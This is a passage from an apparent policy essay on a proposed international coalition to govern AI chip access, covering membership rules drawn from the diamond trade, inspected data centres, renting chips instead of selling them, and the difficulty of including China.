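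The diamond record suggests some rules for membership. Each applicant should get a date for a decision, since Botswana was promised an office without a firm date and still seems to be waiting for it. A large majority of members should be enough to admit a country, so that no single government can hold up an application over an unrelated quarrel. The same majority should be able to suspend a member, and the founders should write that rule before anyone has a particular country in mind.

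This would be clearly better for Malaysia or Brazil than the present controls. They would know what to do to get chips, and the coalition would learn who uses the data centres in those countries.

China is the hard case. Many American officials want to deny it compute because its armed forces could benefit, and no inspection of civilian data centres would satisfy them. If that is the policy, the coalition should say so rather than claim that membership is open to everyone. If China were allowed to join, it might buy the chips it needs and then leave. The draft treaty would require a departing country to give up its chips, but nobody could enforce that in China.

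Renting would reduce that risk. If Chinese companies used chips in inspected data centres in a third country, the coalition could cut them off within hours, but it could not get back chips it had sold them. Scher and colleagues mention a similar safeguard, in which a country places important AI infrastructure where others could seize it if the country withdrew. The coalition could not recall a model already trained in the data centres, so inspectors would have to check large training runs as they happened.

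China would also have to want what the coalition offers. It has been turning away the H200, so access to that chip is unlikely to persuade it to accept inspections. Access to Blackwell chips might, but if Congress bars their sale to China, American negotiators won't be able to make their most attractive offer.
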